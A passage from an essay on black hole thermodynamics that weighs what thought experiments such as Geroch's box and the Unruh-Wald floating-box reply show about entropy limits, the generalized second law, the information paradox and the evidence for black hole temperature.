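2. Lower the box slowly. Its weight pulls on the rope and does work at the top, such as turning a generator. At 1.01 times the radius of the horizon, x is about 0.1, so the generator has already received 90 per cent of mc². At 1.0001 times the radius, it has received 99 per cent.
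3. Open the box and let radiation with a mass of Δm fall into the black hole.
4. Pull the box back up. It is lighter now, so this takes less work than the descent supplied.

The net gain is Δmc²(1 − x), and the black hole receives the remaining Δmc²x. If the box opens at the horizon, x is zero, so all the heat turns into work, its entropy vanishes, and the black hole does not change. The efficiency of a heat engine is at most 1 − T_cold/T_hot, so an engine that turns all its heat into work must have a cold side at absolute zero. Geroch concluded that a black hole has a temperature of zero. This conflicted with Bekenstein's law, which requires the black hole's entropy to grow when the radiation falls in.

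In 1974 Hawking calculated that quantum effects make black holes radiate as if they were warm. A black hole with the Sun's mass would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. The calculation persuaded many physicists that Bekenstein's entropy was real, but it did not explain what was wrong with the box.

Bekenstein's answer in 1981 was that a box has a size:

1. If the box reaches a distance R from its centre, the centre cannot get closer to the horizon than R.
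2. At that distance x is R/2r_s, so a box with energy E adds at least ER/2r_s to the black hole.
3. Extra energy ΔE enlarges the horizon by 16πGr_sΔE/c⁴. The area therefore grows by at least 8πGER/c⁴, whatever the size of the black hole.
4. With the amount of entropy per unit of area that follows from Hawking's temperature, the black hole gains at least 2πkER/ħc, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.
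5. The generalized law is safe as long as nothing that size can hold more entropy than this.

Bekenstein proposed an upper limit on the entropy of anything with a given size and energy. Ordinary things are far below this limit. For a quarter of a kilogram of tea in a cup about ten centimetres across, the limit is about 10⁴¹ k, while the tea's actual entropy is about 10²⁶ k.

William Unruh and Robert Wald objected that a wide, flat box can bring its centre much closer to the horizon than its width suggests, so R would have to be the box's shortest dimension, while the arguments for the limit used the longest. They added that a box could hold more entropy for the same energy if nature contained many more kinds of massless particle. They also thought it was suspicious to protect black hole thermodynamics with a new law about matter that ordinary thermodynamics had never needed.

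In 1982 they offered a different explanation, in which the box floats. Anything held still near the horizon is surrounded by a hot atmosphere, because of the same quantum effects that make black holes radiate. The atmosphere gets hotter further down, so the pressure is greater below the box than above it. The box floats where its energy equals that of the hot radiation it displaces, and this is the best place to open it, because pushing it lower takes extra work. If it is opened there, the black hole gains at least as much entropy as the displaced radiation contains. Thermal radiation has the most entropy possible for its energy and volume, so the box can't have held more. The generalized law therefore holds without any special limit on matter.

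Bekenstein replied that the upward push disappears under some assumptions about the box and its floating point, and that a box can be smaller than the typical wavelengths of the atmosphere it is supposed to float in. Unruh and Wald answered these criticisms over many years. El Skaf and Palacios report that the two sides had not reached agreement when Bekenstein died in 2015.

### Do the theories conflict?

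El Skaf and Palacios think that thought experiments like these reveal a conflict between theories and then suggest ways to resolve it. If the scenario is sound, they count the conflict as "conclusive knowledge", but they consider the resolution a conjecture that deserves much less trust. They add that a real experiment with a box and a black hole would not necessarily teach us more about the conflict, because the conflict concerns what the theories imply, not what nature does.

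This seems right in general, but it depends heavily on the scenario being sound. The no-hair theorem only limits what people outside the black hole can find out. The tea's entropy might still exist behind the horizon, in which case the total never went down. Bekenstein wrote that an observer cannot *exclude* a decrease. Wheeler's cups lead to a contradiction only if we also assume that the second law must hold for what outsiders can observe. Wald did not feel the need for this assumption at first. He thought of the second law as only statistical and was quite comfortable letting it fail.

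Geroch's version is more exact, but it relies on a rope that may not be possible. A wave travels along a rope at the square root of the ratio of the rope's tension to its mass per metre. In a weightless rope that speed would be infinite, but relativity forbids signals faster than light. Geroch's argument is about how much work an engine could extract, so a limit on ropes might matter as much to it as gravity's effect on clocks did to Einstein's box. Such a limit would not help with Wheeler's cups, which need no rope.

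So the support for a conflict is strong, provided we state it carefully. Classical general relativity, applied to a settled black hole, rules out any version of the second law that outside observers could use. Anyone can check this by going through the reasoning, even though nobody can visit a black hole.

### What must a new theory do?

Many physicists draw a stronger conclusion, that a future theory combining gravity with quantum mechanics must satisfy a particular condition, such as the generalized second law or Bekenstein's limit. In *The Limits of Information*, Bekenstein treats such limits as something we have learned from black holes about everyday systems.

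A new theory must avoid the contradiction raised by Geroch's box, but it could do so by implying that entropy is limited, that the box floats, or that the second law sometimes fails. If Unruh and Wald are right that the box floats, Bekenstein's limit on entropy might still be true, but Geroch's box is no reason to believe it. El Skaf and Palacios describe how each side tested the other's answer by changing details, such as the shape of the box. This is a good way to discover that a proposed condition is not general enough, but a condition can survive a few changes without being necessary.

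Hawking radiation led to a second, more famous conflict. A black hole that radiates loses mass and, if nothing else falls in, eventually disappears. In quantum theory, a complete description of an isolated system at one time determines its description at any other, so if someone throws a book into the black hole, it should in principle be possible to recover the text from the final radiation. In Hawking's calculation, however, the radiation depends only on the black hole's mass, charge and angular momentum. In 1976 he concluded that the information is lost and that quantum theory has to change. Others kept quantum theory and looked for a mistake in his treatment of space and time.

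Susskind and Thorlacius, in *Gedanken Experiments involving Black Holes*, belong to the second group. They propose that, for an observer outside, the book's information stays in a hot layer just above the horizon and later escapes, while someone who falls in with the book notices nothing unusual. This seems to require two copies of the information, which quantum theory forbids. An observer could perhaps collect one copy outside, then jump in and find the other. Susskind and Thorlacius argue that no such attempt leads to a contradiction that known physics can establish. They don't claim to derive their proposal from existing theory. Their thought experiments are apologetic in Popper's sense, and show at most that nobody has yet found a contradiction in the proposal.

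In 2013 Ahmed Almheiri and three colleagues argued that three claims about black holes conflict, namely that information gets out, that ordinary quantum theory works outside the horizon, and that someone falling in notices nothing unusual there. They thought the most conservative choice was to give up the third claim, so that the traveller burns up at a "firewall". Other physicists disagree about which claim to give up, and the thought experiment cannot settle which one is false.

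A related puzzle makes the problem more exact. As a black hole radiates, its horizon shrinks, and so does its entropy. Each new bit of radiation is correlated with something left inside, so by Hawking's calculation the total correlation keeps growing. If the black hole's entropy counts everything that can be inside, the correlation cannot exceed it, but the calculation implies that it does after the Page time, when the two are equal. Arderucio Costa (2024), in *Is the Page-time paradox paradoxical?*, traces the problem to five assumptions that each sound reasonable, and argues that several need clarifying before the puzzle counts as a paradox. One of his worries is that the argument applies thermodynamics to a system that never reaches equilibrium. Wilkes complained about this sort of gap, although here physicists have equations they can use to look for it.

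A condition gets better support when a theory meets it without having been designed to. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count the microscopic states of certain idealized black holes and obtained the entropy that Bekenstein and Hawking's work implies. This agreement is some evidence for both string theory and Bekenstein and Hawking's work, but it cannot replace a test, because neither the states nor the entropy had been observed. Physicists can reasonably use the generalized law to guide the search for a new theory, but it is too early to reject a theory merely for breaking it.

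### Do real black holes have a temperature?

The claim that nature behaves this way needs the most support but gets the least from the box thought experiment. Bekenstein and Geroch started from the same physics and disagreed about whether a black hole has any temperature. The disagreement continues. Curiel (2014), in *Classical Black Holes Are Hot*, uses what he calls Carnot-Geroch cycles to argue that black holes are hot even without quantum theory.

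Most of the support comes from elsewhere. Wallace's *The case for black hole thermodynamics* (2017) argues that black holes are thermodynamic systems in the fullest sense. Carlip's *Black Hole Thermodynamics* (2014) calls it "almost certain" that physicists are seeing something real, because many calculations with different approximations agree. But different calculations can share an assumption, such as that quantum theory works as usual close to a horizon, and their agreement is no evidence for that assumption. The philosopher Craig Callender, who is more sceptical, says in Quanta Magazine's *Are We All Wrong About Black Holes?* (2019) that we understand why a gas obeys the laws of thermodynamics because we know about its particles, but that we have no solid account of this kind for black holes.

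Wüthrich, in *Are black holes about information?* (2017), accepts that thought experiments give the idea some support, but holds that only observation and experiment can establish it. There has been some progress on observation. In September 2025 the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA teams reported that two black holes with a combined horizon area of about 240,000 square kilometres had merged into one with an area of about 400,000. This agrees very well with Hawking's theorem that the area cannot shrink. But the theorem belongs to classical general relativity, so someone who denies that area has anything to do with entropy would have expected the same result.

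Physicists have also built laboratory imitations of black holes in which a fluid flows faster than sound, so sound waves cannot escape upstream, much as light cannot escape a black hole. Some of these have produced a version of Hawking's radiation. They are good evidence that his mathematics applies to fluids, but we can learn about black holes from them only if we have a reason to think that space near a horizon behaves like the fluid in the relevant way.

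Hawking's prediction that black holes radiate is hopeless to test on one with the mass of the Sun, because the rest of the sky, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, would drown out its radiation. Small black holes would be much hotter. If the early universe produced any with about the mass of a small mountain, they should now be ending in bursts of gamma rays. Astronomers have looked for these bursts but have not confirmed any. Finding one would be strong evidence that black holes have a temperature, but not finding any might only mean that such black holes are rare or never formed.
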